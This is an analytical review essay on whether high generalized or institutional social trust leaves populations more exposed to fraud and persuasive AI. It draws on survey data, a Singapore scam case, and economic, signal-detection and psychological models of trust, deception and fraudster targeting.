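# Does High Social Trust Make Populations More Exploitable by Persuasive AI?

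## What social trust is and what exploiting it would mean

Social trust is people's readiness to expect honest behaviour from others in their society. Researchers mostly study one form, generalized trust, which is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* (Carl and Billari, 2014) distinguishes it from particularized trust, which people place in family and close friends. The paper reviews earlier research linking generalized trust to faster economic growth, more efficient public institutions, and, among individuals, more volunteering and better self-reported health. Generalized trust varies widely between countries. In early 2025, 83% of adults in Sweden said that most people can be trusted, compared with 14% in Turkey.

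Police forces and journalists often describe high trust as a weakness too, since a person who expects honesty may not look for deceit. Persuasive AI makes this more worrying because it can reach very large numbers of people at once, whether by imitating a bank clerk, arguing a political case or giving financial advice. The term covers any AI system that changes beliefs or behaviour through text, voice or conversation, whether or not anyone meant it to mislead.

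### Kinds of trust

*How scammers exploit fear and urgency to target victims* (Chor, 2026) describes a communications professional in Singapore, whom it calls June. In February 2025 she took a call at work from a man who said he represented Citibank. He passed her to people posing as a police officer and a central bank representative, who told her that she was a suspect in a money-laundering case. They said she should move at least 80% of her money into a new account to protect her assets. She had transferred about half of that sum from her account at another bank, DBS, and was about to send the rest when DBS phoned and stopped her.

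June fell for an impersonation scam, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a bank, the police or another trusted body. The callers used her institutional trust, meaning confidence in bodies such as the police, courts, banks, government, science or the press. She may or may not also believe that most strangers are honest.

The officials contacted her on WhatsApp and appeared on video calls, both of which were warning signs. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the psychologist Alessandra Teunisse defines gullibility as accepting a false premise despite cues that the source may be untrustworthy. She uses "trust" to mean only a general expectation that people are reliable. When she and her colleagues measured both by questionnaire, the two were unrelated. Their gullibility scale relies on self-description, with items such as "If anyone is likely to fall for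 a scam, it's me", so it may partly reflect what past victims have learned about themselves.

The call that saved June was also an unexpected call from someone claiming to work for a bank. Discernment is the ability to tell trustworthy people, messages or systems from untrustworthy ones, so a discerning customer would have hung up on the false Citibank man and listened to DBS. Discernment is different from a person's threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before refusing. With a lower threshold and no more discernment, June might have hung up on both callers.

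Suppose she had asked a chatbot whether the court order was genuine. A survey question about depending on such advice would measure her trust in AI. Her reliance, meaning whether she acted on the advice, would be measured by what she then did with her money. People who tell interviewers they distrust AI may still follow its advice. Calibrated reliance would mean following the chatbot when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

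### How surveys measure generalized trust

Researchers usually measure social trust with a single survey question. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, which has polled American adults since 1972, ask whether "most people can be trusted" or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The World Values Survey, which covers some 80 societies, words the second option similarly, as needing "to be very careful". The European Social Survey uses a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that most people can be trusted. The scale picks up smaller differences than a choice between two answers, but each respondent has to decide what a number such as 6 means.

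The newest figures for a wide range of countries come from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025). Its interviewers offered two blunter answers, that most people can be trusted or that most people can't.

| Country | Most people can be trusted (%) | Most people can't be trusted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 83 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 79 | 20 |
| Canada | 73 | 26 |
| Germany | 72 | 27 |
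| Japan | 65 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 64 | 34 |
| United States | 55 | 44 |
| France | 44 | 54 |
| Italy | 43 | 56 |
| India | 38 | 60 |
| Brazil | 22 | 77 |
| Kenya | 20 | 80 |
| Mexico | 18 | 82 |
| Turkey | 14 | 84 |

Social trust tends to be higher in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), the analysis that accompanies these figures, reports median trust of 59% across 16 high-income countries and 27% across nine middle-income ones. Trust also changes over time. Between 2020 and 2025 it rose 12 points in Sweden and 13 in Germany, while in Indonesia it rose from 41% to 53% in a single year. Such a large change in one year suggests that the survey answer reflects more than a deep cultural trait.

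Wording may also affect the results. Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly* presents results from the World Values Survey and its European sister study, which use the "very careful" alternative. It puts France and Italy at around 26%, far below Pew's 44% and 43%. The surveys date from different years, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but someone can easily think most people are honest and still think it wise to be careful with them. This ambiguity is awkward for a study of fraud, because caution might protect a trusting person.

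A distrustful answer also doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion of other people. In Kenya 20% say that most people can be trusted, yet 72% rate the morality of their compatriots as good, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* (2026). In India the figures are 38% and 88%. People may be reporting how much misplaced trust would harm them, or how little help they expect from the courts if a deal goes wrong. Researchers also lose information when they code the answers. The General Social Survey records "it depends" as a separate answer, but Carl and Billari, following earlier studies, counted it as a failure to trust, even though a discerning person might give that answer.

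### The claim and its rival

Nordic police forces have made the claim most directly. Økokrim's *Nordic threat assessment on online fraud 2024* (2024), which Norway's economic-crime authority produced with its counterparts in the region, says that high trust in other people and in government eases commerce but leaves the Nordic countries "vulnerable to exploitation by fraudsters". The only source cited for that passage is a chart of answers to the "most people can be trusted" question, which shows that Nordic trust is high but does not measure its effect on fraud. The assessment lists other attractions for criminals: wealth, easy access to large loans, digitised daily life, and public registers where anyone can look up a person's age, income and address.

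Another item on the list, "trust rather than control", concerns public administration. Nordic welfare and tax offices check only a small part of what people report. The Norwegian Police's *Police Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) describes the risk of fraud as particularly high in trust-based public schemes with little supervision. That risk comes from how officials designed the schemes, and it would remain even if every Norwegian became suspicious of strangers.

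The argument about Singapore is similar but concerns a different kind of trust. Abbugao (2026), in *Singapore turns tide in evolving fight against scams*, says the city-state attracts scammers because of its high incomes, hyperconnectivity and public trust in institutions. An asset-recovery professional called Singaporeans "rich and naive" in a remark to the *Financial Times*, quoted in Firstpost's *$242 million and counting* (2025). Michael Meadon, who works on financial-crime risk at the London Stock Exchange Group, told Chor that scammers are "parasitic on pro-social behaviours", such as following a police officer's instructions.

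Singaporeans do not score high on generalized trust. *Two-thirds of Singaporeans wary of trusting other people* (Elangovan, 2021) reports that in the World Values Survey of 2019–20, 65.4% said that one must be very careful with people, and close to 82% had little or no trust in strangers. Respondents to the same survey had high confidence in the state's institutions, according to The Straits Times (2021). If trust does expose Singaporeans to fraud, institutional trust is the more likely cause. Grouping Singapore with Sweden as "high-trust societies" therefore mixes the hypothesis that generalized trust makes people exploitable with the hypothesis that institutional trust does.

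The rival claim is that trusting people judge others better, and trust widely because they are seldom wrong. Carl and Billari offer indirect support. Among 13,568 respondents to the General Social Survey, people with the highest score on a ten-word vocabulary test were 34 percentage points more likely to trust others than people with the lowest, after adjustment for education, income and other characteristics. One explanation they consider is that intelligent people pick companions who are unlikely to betray them. Another is that intelligent people recognise situations in which anyone would be tempted to cheat, such as the repayment of a large debt.

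A vocabulary test does not measure how well someone detects liars, however. Teunisse found that gullible people tended to have weak social intelligence, the ability to read other people's cues and motives, but that gullibility was unrelated to general cognitive ability. So the link between trust and intelligence, though solid, does not by itself show that trusting people can spot fraud.

### Approaches, compliance and loss

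Exploitability is the expected loss from deception. For losses of money it can take the form of a product:

expected loss per person = deceptive approaches received × share of approaches that succeed × average loss per success

In a hypothetical country, each adult receives 100 deceptive approaches a year, one in 10,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the expected loss is $50 per adult per year. In a neighbouring country, people are twice as likely to comply with each approach but receive half as many, so their expected loss is also $50. Loss figures alone would not show that the second population is easier to deceive.

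Trust could raise or lower the number of fraudulent approaches people receive. Fraudsters have reason to go where they expect success, and trusting people may be readier to answer an unknown number. But people may trust one another because few of their neighbours cheat. In that case, the base rate of deception, meaning the share of approaches or messages that are deceptive, starts low. Online crime weakens this protection because it lets cheats elsewhere reach them. Økokrim attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud to international crime groups, though it finds that young men with Nordic citizenship often commit the bank scams. Many fraudulent approaches may have little to do with trust. ScamShield's *Why do people fall prey to scams*, a Singapore government page, cites high connectivity, with 99% of households online, and the overconfidence that can come from familiarity with technology.

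Icelanders report some of the highest social trust in the world, and until recently few online scams reached them. An expert quoted by Insurance Journal (2019) explained that in most countries people learn caution online because someone around them has been scammed. Icelanders had not learned this way, so the sudden exposure hurt them more. On this account, they were vulnerable because they lacked experience, which a trusting population can gain.

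The claim about good faith applies most directly to compliance per approach. A person who presumes honesty may need stronger evidence before refusing, and someone who respects the police may obey a false officer. But trust in institutions can also lead people to heed genuine warnings. After believing the false officials, June believed DBS when it called her. She told Chor that without the bank's call she would probably have completed the transfer, even after a compulsory cooling-off period. If a population had no confidence in banks, scammers posing as bankers would fail, but real bankers would have trouble stopping any other fraud.

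The loss from each successful fraud depends heavily on what the victim owns or can borrow, which is one reason rich countries attract fraud however trusting their people are. Trust between people who know each other can increase that loss. Teunisse describes Arthur Stimpson, an English chartered surveyor who received an email in 2007 saying he had won £2.7 million in a lottery. He paid £50,000 of his own money in "administrative costs" and persuaded at least thirteen people in his village to lend him more, in sums from £10,000 to £400,000. The lenders only had to trust their neighbour, who believed the email. Affinity fraud, which spreads through a group whose members trust one another, such as a congregation, works through similar ties. It relies on particularized trust, so a low national score on the "most people" question offers no obvious protection.

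### Individuals and countries

Researchers could examine the claim by comparing trusting people with less trusting people in the same country, or by comparing trusting countries with less trusting ones. The two comparisons may give different results. Statisticians call inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy, and inferring group behaviour from individual differences is no more reliable.

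Within Norway, trusting people might lose less to fraud than their suspicious neighbours, perhaps because they are better educated. Norway as a whole could still lose more than a low-trust country, because foreign criminals prefer to target rich people who use instant payments. Open registers list trusting and suspicious Norwegians alike, so comparing them with each other would not reveal this country-wide exposure. It is just as possible that trusting people lose more than their neighbours everywhere, while high-trust countries lose less because they have fewer cheats and better policing.

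Comparisons between individuals can also mislead. Fraud may make its victims less trusting, which can hide any effect of trust on the chance of becoming a victim. Age can distort the comparison too, because older people are more trusting than younger people in some places and less trusting in others. Pew Research Center found that 80% of Australians aged 50 and over trust most people, compared with 55% of those aged 34 and under. In Singapore, Elangovan reported that about one in four people over 65 trust most people, compared with at least one in three of those younger. If fraudsters in both countries targeted older people, trust would appear to raise the risk of fraud in Australia and lower it in Singapore, even if it had no effect in either.

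### Three uses of AI

*Cybercrime 2026* (2026), a report by Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service, highlights AI's value to criminals for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), tailoring attacks automatically and producing content. Abbugao cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as lower-tech versions. AI can raise both the number of fraud attempts and the share that succeed. Victims usually don't know that a machine is involved, so their opinion of AI offers little protection. The fraud depends on their trust in the person or institution that the machine imitates.

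An AI system can also persuade people directly, as when a chatbot argues with someone about politics or health. There may be no criminal using it, and its arguments may be true. Any loss is then a false belief or a regretted choice, which is harder to count than money. A change of mind is evidence of exploitation only if the new belief is less well founded than the old one.

Finally, people consult AI as an assistant and sometimes accept its errors. They start the exchange themselves, and often nobody intends to deceive them. In the formula, consultations replace approaches, and reliance on wrong advice replaces compliance. Trust in AI matters most directly in this case. Someone who trusts strangers does not necessarily trust AI, and separate surveys examine whether the two kinds of trust rise together.

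## Theoretical models of trust and deception

Trust could affect each of the three factors in expected loss, and researchers in economics, psychology and computer security have modelled how. Most of them wrote before AI could hold a convincing conversation. Their models make assumptions about how common lies are, how easily people notice them and how much effort they take to tell, and AI is changing all of these.

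### Trust as an investment

*The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) treats trust as a belief about how many people are honest, so a person can trust too little as well as too much. In the model, an investor gives money to a random partner. An honest partner pays back an agreed share of the proceeds, while a cheat keeps everything. The investor cannot tell them apart, so he decides how much to invest based on t, the proportion of partners he believes are honest. The true proportion is p. Investment here also includes the effort an employee puts in while hoping for promotion and the ideas a researcher shares with a co-author.

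Suppose that an honest partner pays back 20√S on a stake of S. The investor expects to gain 20t√S − S. He does best by raising the stake until one more unit would add only one unit to the expected repayment. That happens when 10t/√S = 1, which gives a stake of 100t². His belief determines the stake, but the true share of honest partners determines what comes back. His average gain is

20p√(100t²) − 100t² = 100(2pt − t²) = 100p² − 100(t − p)²

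The last term is the penalty for a mistaken belief, and it disappears when t equals p. Butler and colleagues prove more generally that income peaks at this point whenever returns grow with the stake at a diminishing rate. Here are three investors in a population where 80% of partners are honest:

| Belief (t) | Stake | Average loss to cheats | Average gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 28 |
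| 0.8 | 64 | 12.8 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The well-informed investor loses sixteen times as much to cheats as the suspicious one, yet earns more than twice as much overall. Exploitability always rises with trust in this model. A researcher who counted only fraud losses would judge the suspicious investor the wisest of the three, although he earns the least. Complete trust reduces earnings only slightly in such an honest population, because an investor can overestimate honesty by at most 0.2 but underestimate it by as much as 0.8.

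High trust becomes a mistake when honesty falls faster than people's beliefs about it. If the honest share drops to 0.5 but the investor still believes it is 0.8, his average gain falls from 64 to 16. Had he updated his belief to 0.5, he would have gained 25. So 39 of the 48 points he lost come from the shortage of honest partners, which would hurt any investor, and 9 come from his outdated belief. If he still believed 0.8 when the honest share fell below 0.4, he would lose money on average.

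Beliefs about other people's honesty may well be slow to change. Butler and colleagues observe that these beliefs persist strongly across generations, and suggest that people judge others by themselves, so that an honest person expects honesty. AI could meanwhile let fraudsters place many more calls, which would lower the share of honest people among unknown callers but not in the population. A Swede who says that most people can be trusted could then be wrong about unknown callers even though she is right about Swedes. She would need to form a separate, lower opinion of unexpected calls, but could do so without thinking worse of people in general.

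The model also allows trusting and distrustful people to judge others equally accurately. If every investor correctly judged the people in their own circle, those with more honest partners would trust more and earn more, so income would rise steadily with trust. In European survey data, income instead peaks at about 7 on the 0–10 trust scale, which Butler and colleagues take as a sign that some people misjudge others.

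Random matching is the model's least realistic feature for a study of fraud, since it means trusting people attract no more cheats than anyone else. The economists acknowledge that swindlers may seek out trusting people. They also mention Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud may have caught trusting people even if he did not single them out. Deliberate targeting would make high trust more costly than the example implies, but it would not explain why very distrustful people also earn less.

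### Suspicion and false alarms

Butler's investor knows nothing about his partner, but someone judging whether a phone call is a scam usually has a little evidence, such as an odd turn of phrase or a demand for secrecy. Signal detection theory describes how to make decisions with imperfect evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates it with a commuter who looks out of the window to decide whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a missed detection. The best choice depends on how the sky looks, how common rain is, and how much the commuter minds getting wet.

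For phone calls, refusing a genuine caller is a false alarm and complying with a fraudster is a miss. Suppose every call arouses some amount of suspicion, x. Among genuine callers, x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among fraudsters, x is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d′. The value of d′ represents discernment, and it depends on both the fraudster's skill at imitation and the listener's skill at noticing. The listener refuses any call that arouses more suspicion than a threshold, c. More trusting people have a higher threshold, but we can't infer their d′ from it.

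The best threshold follows from comparing the two possible errors. Let q be the share of calls that are fraudulent. At a given level of suspicion, the fraudsters' distribution is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the genuine callers'. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

q × exp(d′x − d′²/2) × miss cost > (1 − q) × false-alarm cost

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

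c = d′/2 + ln[((1 − q)/q) × (false-alarm cost/miss cost)]/d′

The first term puts the threshold halfway between the two groups. The second raises it when fraud is rare and lowers it when missed fraud does a lot of harm. A high threshold is therefore the right policy in a sufficiently honest society, and a person who adopts it is not necessarily gullible.

In the following examples, falling for one fraud counts as much as refusing 50 genuine callers. The last column adds up both kinds of error over 1,000 calls, counting each genuine caller refused as 1.

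| Discernment (d′) | Fraudulent calls (q) | Frauds that succeed | Genuine callers refused | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 26% | 9% | 217 |
| 1 | 1% | 57% | 12% | 404 |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 866 |

The second row differs from the first only in that the fraudsters are better imitators. More than twice as many frauds succeed, even though the listener uses the best available threshold. In the bottom row fraud is also ten times as common, and the listener's best response is to refuse almost everyone. Refusing every call would cost 900, which is hardly more than this best response costs. Keeping the old threshold would cost about 2,970, because 57 of the 100 fraudsters would get through.

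If cues did nothing to help the listener tell fraudulent calls from honest ones (d′ = 0), only the share of fraudulent calls would matter. The listener should then accept every call if fewer than one in 51 is fraudulent, and refuse every call if the share is higher. A fairly small increase in fraud could therefore, in principle, lead a population of sensible people to stop answering the phone.

Real people can also hang up and ring the bank on its published number, an option the calculation leaves out. This check supplies new evidence, so it improves discernment rather than just moving the threshold. It works even when the imitation is perfect, provided the fraudster does not control the second line.

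### Belief by default

The communication researcher Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people usually believe what others tell them, and don't even consider that it might be a lie until something triggers suspicion. Signal detection theory, by contrast, assumes that the listener weighs up each call. Levine considers the default to belief sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could hardly function if everyone doubted everything. The drawback is that a lie succeeds when nothing triggers suspicion.

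Research assistants in psychology experiments often pose as fellow participants, and *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that real participants almost never suspect them. People do slightly better than chance in conventional lie-detection experiments, but those experiments ask them to judge honesty, which itself triggers suspicion.

According to Levine's reading of the evidence, suspicion makes people better at detecting lies but worse at recognising truths, leaving their average accuracy about the same. They still judge truths more accurately than lies, a pattern Levine calls the veracity effect, so their overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages they hear are true. Someone who correctly judges 70% of honest messages and 40% of lies would be right 55% of the time if half the messages were honest, and almost 70% of the time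 if 99% were. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied this mix in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, and accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages in all three. By the same reasoning, if AI made lies more common, people would be wrong more often even if they were no more credulous.

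Watching for signs of lying offers little protection. Levine puts people's ability to tell lies from truths this way at about 0.4 standard deviations. As a rough guide, a d′ of 0.4 in the example with 1% fraud would let 93% of frauds succeed even at the best threshold. Levine (2022) explains in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that people judge a speaker's whole manner, which is often misleading. They believe confident, friendly liars and doubt honest people who are awkward, including some autistic people. Levine recommends ignoring manner and checking what the person says against known facts.

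An AI voice could lie confidently on every call. Checking what callers say would then be more reliable than judging how they sound. If a police force never asks people to move their savings, a caller who does so in its name is a fraud, however convincing the call. But AI can also help fraudsters gather true details about a target, which makes what they say harder to fault.

Truth-default theory complicates the claim that high trust makes people exploitable. If nearly everyone believes others by default, a person's answer to the "most people can be trusted" question should reveal little about whether they will fall for a fraud that gives them no cause for suspicion. Trusting and suspicious people would differ mainly in what they do after something has raised doubts. This difference would matter less as AI gets better at removing the oddities that raise those doubts.

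### Constant vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) rejects the idea that people trust by default. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote it, has since argued that people are hard to fool. The paper was responding to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose work Levine later drew on. Gilbert told participants that they would learn words in Hopi, then showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement at first and the distraction had kept them from correcting it.

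Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers repeated the procedure with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. They also argue on logical grounds that people can become critical when circumstances call for it only if they are already monitoring those circumstances. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still loosely track everyone's path, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and makes ordinary trust possible.

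People can be vigilant about the source of a message or its content. A good source has to be competent and well disposed towards the listener, and even three-year-olds prefer informants with these qualities. Reputation helps adults judge both, because someone who will meet the same people again has a reason not to mislead them. Sperber and colleagues agree with Levine that liars seldom give themselves away by their behaviour. They disagree about whether people are always monitoring to some degree. The experiments in which research assistants fool everyone do not settle this, because participants might never have checked, or might have checked and found nothing wrong.

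Street proposes a middle position, in which people make informed judgments but have few useful clues. When they have none, they make an educated guess that the speaker is honest because most speakers are, as Stel and van Dijk (2021) summarise it in *Response*. This would look just like a truth default as long as lying stayed rare. Under Street's account, if AI makes lying common, people should start to doubt unfamiliar messages once they learn of the change, whereas under Levine's they would need a trigger each time.

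The science-education researcher Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts Mercier's case for vigilance in human conversation but denies that it carries over to chatbots. A person who speaks fluently and confidently risks embarrassment if they turn out to be wrong, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. Developers train language models to give answers that readers like, and these answers are fluent and confident whether or not they are correct. Readers still respond to the confidence, even though nobody has staked a reputation on the answer. The companies that sell chatbots do have reputations to protect, but these depend on the product as a whole and give readers little help in judging a single claim.

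Readers can still check the content, but only as far as their knowledge allows. Kubsch imagines a student asking why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. Anyone who knows that energy is conserved can easily reject the answer that each bounce "uses up" energy. An answer that blames the negative work done by gravity is also wrong, since gravity does equal positive work on the way down, but its correct-sounding terms may persuade a student who had slight doubts. Using the signal-detection distinction, Kubsch argues that ignorance reduces the student's ability to tell good answers from bad, while deference to a confident tone shifts the point at which she starts to question them. His argument is theoretical, and he says that nobody has yet measured vigilance as a disposition and tested it in cases where AI is confidently wrong.

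Impersonation defeats vigilance differently, by leading listeners to judge the wrong people. June's callers had no reputation of their own, but the police and the central bank did. A listener who asks herself whether the police are competent and well-meaning will reach a reassuring answer, but it won't apply to the caller. The better an institution's record, the more useful a convincing imitation of it is to a deceiver. Impersonation is much older than AI, but AI makes it easy to imitate voices, faces and official prose without the flaws that used to give impostors away. Institutional trust is therefore more exposed here than generalized trust, because the victim has good reason to trust the institution and is wrong only about who is calling.

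### Learning by trusting

In *Trust and Social Intelligence* (2011), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reversed the claim that trusting people are exploitable. He describes asking hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one advising that "it's best to regard everyone as a thief" and the other that the social world contains no devils. Of the students, 66% thought that people who believed the first proverb were smarter, and 54% thought them more likely to succeed, but Yamagishi believed the opposite.

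His emancipation theory starts from the fact that staying with familiar partners is safe but can mean missing better opportunities. A trader who deals only with cousins avoids many cheats but misses every better offer from outside the family. Generalized trust frees people from such ties by making them willing to deal with strangers. Because some strangers are dishonest, people who deal with them have good reason to develop social intelligence. This skill lets them trust strangers more safely, and without it they are safer assuming that strangers are dishonest.

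Distrust then perpetuates itself. People who avoid strangers get no practice at judging them, so they do badly when they have to, and each bad experience confirms their distrust. Mercier, who discussed the underlying reason with Yamagishi in 2017, described it in an essay that Big Think republished. Someone who lets an acquaintance stay for a few days learns whether he is a good guest, while someone who refuses never finds out. Mistaken trust is painful and obvious, but mistaken distrust usually goes unnoticed, so people tend to become too wary.

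The argument holds only if people make all-or-nothing choices. In the investment example, even the investor with a belief of 0.2 stakes a little, and after enough small stakes he could see that four partners in five pay him back. By contrast, someone who refuses a call or a visitor doesn't learn whether that person was honest. It is also unclear whether trusting others builds social skill, because socially skilled people may become more trusting as a result of their skill. Yamagishi's own experiments, in which high trusters predicted strangers' choices more accurately, are compatible with either explanation.

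Practice improves judgment only when people find out whether they were right, and AI makes this less likely. The victim of an investment scam eventually learns the truth, but perhaps only after losing her savings, and by then fraudsters may be using a different method. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claim about a vaccine, or follows its slightly bad financial advice, may never discover the error. The trusting person would then be as poorly informed as the distrustful one. Skill at reading human intentions may also be of little use against a synthetic voice that shows none of the usual signs of nervousness or greed. Under emancipation theory, trusting people therefore have an advantage mainly where feedback is quick and mistakes are small, as in a local market or an online shop with reliable reviews.

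### How fraudsters choose their targets

All these models take the share of dishonest approaches as given, but fraudsters decide whom to approach. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats this decision as another signal-detection problem, with the fraudster now trying to avoid false alarms. Sending a mass email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes hours, and the time spent on anyone who eventually sees through the story is wasted.

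Let v be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the fraudster's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who pays nothing. Pursuing everyone is profitable when vG exceeds (1 − v)C, or

v > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a fraudster who targets everyone loses money unless a success brings in at least 99 times what a failure costs. When it brings in less, he has to pick out promising targets, which he does imperfectly. Herley considers a fraudster who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure, and who can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. When 10% of people would pay, he maximizes profit by defrauding 8.2% of the population. When 1% would pay, he maximizes it by defrauding only 0.34%. A tenfold fall in the number of susceptible people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, because most of the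 remaining susceptible people are no longer profitable to find.

If trust raises the share of people who would pay, the model implies that a modest difference in trust between two countries could produce a large difference in fraud. Other modest differences between countries could have the same effect. Herley stresses that a rich person is not necessarily a good target, because the fraudster also needs a way to move the money irreversibly.

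Herley argues that an absurd story saves the fraudster work, because sceptics delete the message and those who reply are unusually likely to pay. In a catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named other countries in West Africa, although many readers associate the region with this fraud. According to Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, the argument's weakest point is that Herley has no data on which emails extract money. Inexperienced criminals may just copy a famous format and seldom succeed. Herley's formula for profitable targeting does not depend on which explanation is right.

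AI lowers the cost of fraud by taking over the correspondence with targets. Suppose that each victim brings in $2,000 and that pursuing a target costs $20 in labour. Pursuing everyone breaks even if 1% of people would pay. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 20 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.01%. In a trusting country where 2% would pay, indiscriminate fraud is profitable at either cost, but in a distrustful country where 0.5% would pay, it is profitable only at the lower one. Cheap AI could therefore expose distrustful populations that fraudsters previously ignored, and narrow the gap in how many approaches each country receives. It also removes the need to screen out sceptics with absurd stories. Fraudsters who can afford to talk to sceptics will send messages plausible enough to draw them in, removing a clue that used to protect them.

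Variety among potential victims also offers some protection. In another of Herley's examples, splitting one group of susceptible people into 20 smaller groups, each vulnerable to a different story, reduces the number of victims 17-fold. High institutional trust could weaken this protection. Where almost everyone respects the same police force and uses the same few banks, a scammer can use one script for most of the population. In a country with weaker and more fragmented loyalties, each person might require a different approach. This was once too laborious to be worthwhile, but automated tailoring makes producing many scripts nearly as easy as producing one.

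One person's caution can also protect another, because fraudsters make fewer attempts where fraud pays badly. If most people in a country refuse suspicious calls, the trusting minority receives fewer of them. Sperber and colleagues similarly suggest that most communication is honest partly because vigilant listeners leave few occasions when lying benefits the speaker. A trusting person could therefore be fairly safe in a wary country but at greater risk in a trusting one, even with the same threshold and discernment. This protection lasts only while failed attempts take the fraudster time or money, and AI is reducing both.

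## Laboratory tests of whether trusting people are easier to fool

If trust only raises a person's threshold for suspicion, trusting people should believe more lies and more truths than distrustful people do. If trust goes with skill at judging others, as Yamagishi argued, trusting people should catch more lies. Psychologists have tested these predictions with written stories, games for money and filmed interviews.

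### Rotter's distinction

The psychologist Julian Rotter defined interpersonal trust as a general expectation that one can rely on what other people say, promise or write. In his review of earlier studies, *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility* (1980), he concluded that trusting people are no more gullible than distrustful people. He also found that people who trust more are less likely to lie, and that both trusting and distrustful people prefer them as friends.

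Rotter's conclusion depends on his definitions, which resemble Teunisse's. He defined trust as believing others when there is no clear reason to disbelieve them, and gullibility as naivety or foolishness. These definitions leave out frauds that give no clear warning sign. A customer who pays a flawless imitation of her bank loses her money even though she is not gullible in Rotter's sense.

### Predicting what strangers will do

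Yamagishi and his colleagues in Japan went further and argued that trusting people notice more. Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998), in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, asked participants to read stories about a person who could act in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and to estimate how likely the trustworthy act was. Without further information, high trusters gave higher estimates than low trusters. But high trusters lowered their estimates more than low trusters did after reading something unfavourable about the person.

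However, high trusters' estimates also started higher, so they had more room to fall. Suppose a high truster starts at 70% and a low truster at 50%, and bad news brings both down to 30%. The high truster's estimate has fallen twice as far, but the two are now equally wary. People's protection from fraud depends on their final estimate.

Low trusters may be just as responsive to favourable information about a person. Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, questioned the trust scale in the earlier work and ran two experiments and a postal survey with a different scale. Low trusters reacted strongly to favourable information and quickly became inclined to trust the person it described. This matters for fraud because fraudsters control much of what their targets learn about them. If an investment scammer pays out a small early profit, for example, a suspicious person might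 find it especially convincing.

Other experiments tested accuracy directly, often with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Because they play only once, neither can punish the other later. In Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi's *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust* (1997), participants talked briefly face to face and then judged who had cooperated. High trusters judged more accurately than low trusters.

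The advantage was less consistent among people who already knew each other. *Cheater Detection in Social Exchange* (Yamagishi and Kosugi, 1999) reports three experiments with classmates who had known each other for some months. Overall, the classmates did no better than chance at telling who had cooperated. High trusters were more accurate when the game was anonymous, but socially anxious people were more accurate when the players knew whom they were playing with. The anxious participants also knew more about who liked whom in the class. Trusting people may be better at judging someone's general character, and anxious people better at following relationships within a group.

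Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust and Belief about Others*, objected that a choice in a prisoner's dilemma is a poor measure of character, because an honest player may refuse to cooperate for fear of being exploited. In a different game, they found no link between trust and accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on how far participants believed other people have absorbed social norms.

*The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2020) extended the test from pairs to groups. It studied 107 female first-year psychology students at a Japanese university, in groups of 11 to 16. Each student received 500 yen and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. Each 100 yen a student contributed returned at most 18 yen to her. The students then sat around a table and judged which of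 the others had contributed at least half their money.

The students were right 55% of the time. Accuracy rose with trust, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.39). At that rate, a student one standard deviation more trusting than average would be correct roughly three percentage points more often. More trusting students were better at recognising those who had contributed, but no better at spotting those who had not (a correlation of −0.04), and spotting non-contributors is the skill that would protect them from cheats.

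After the researchers adjusted for personality, the share of contributors in each group, and how often each student guessed "contributor", trust correlated at 0.22 with both recognizing contributors and recognizing non-contributors. These two correlations are largely the same result, because if two students in the same group name the same number of contributors, the one who names more of them correctly must also name fewer wrongly.

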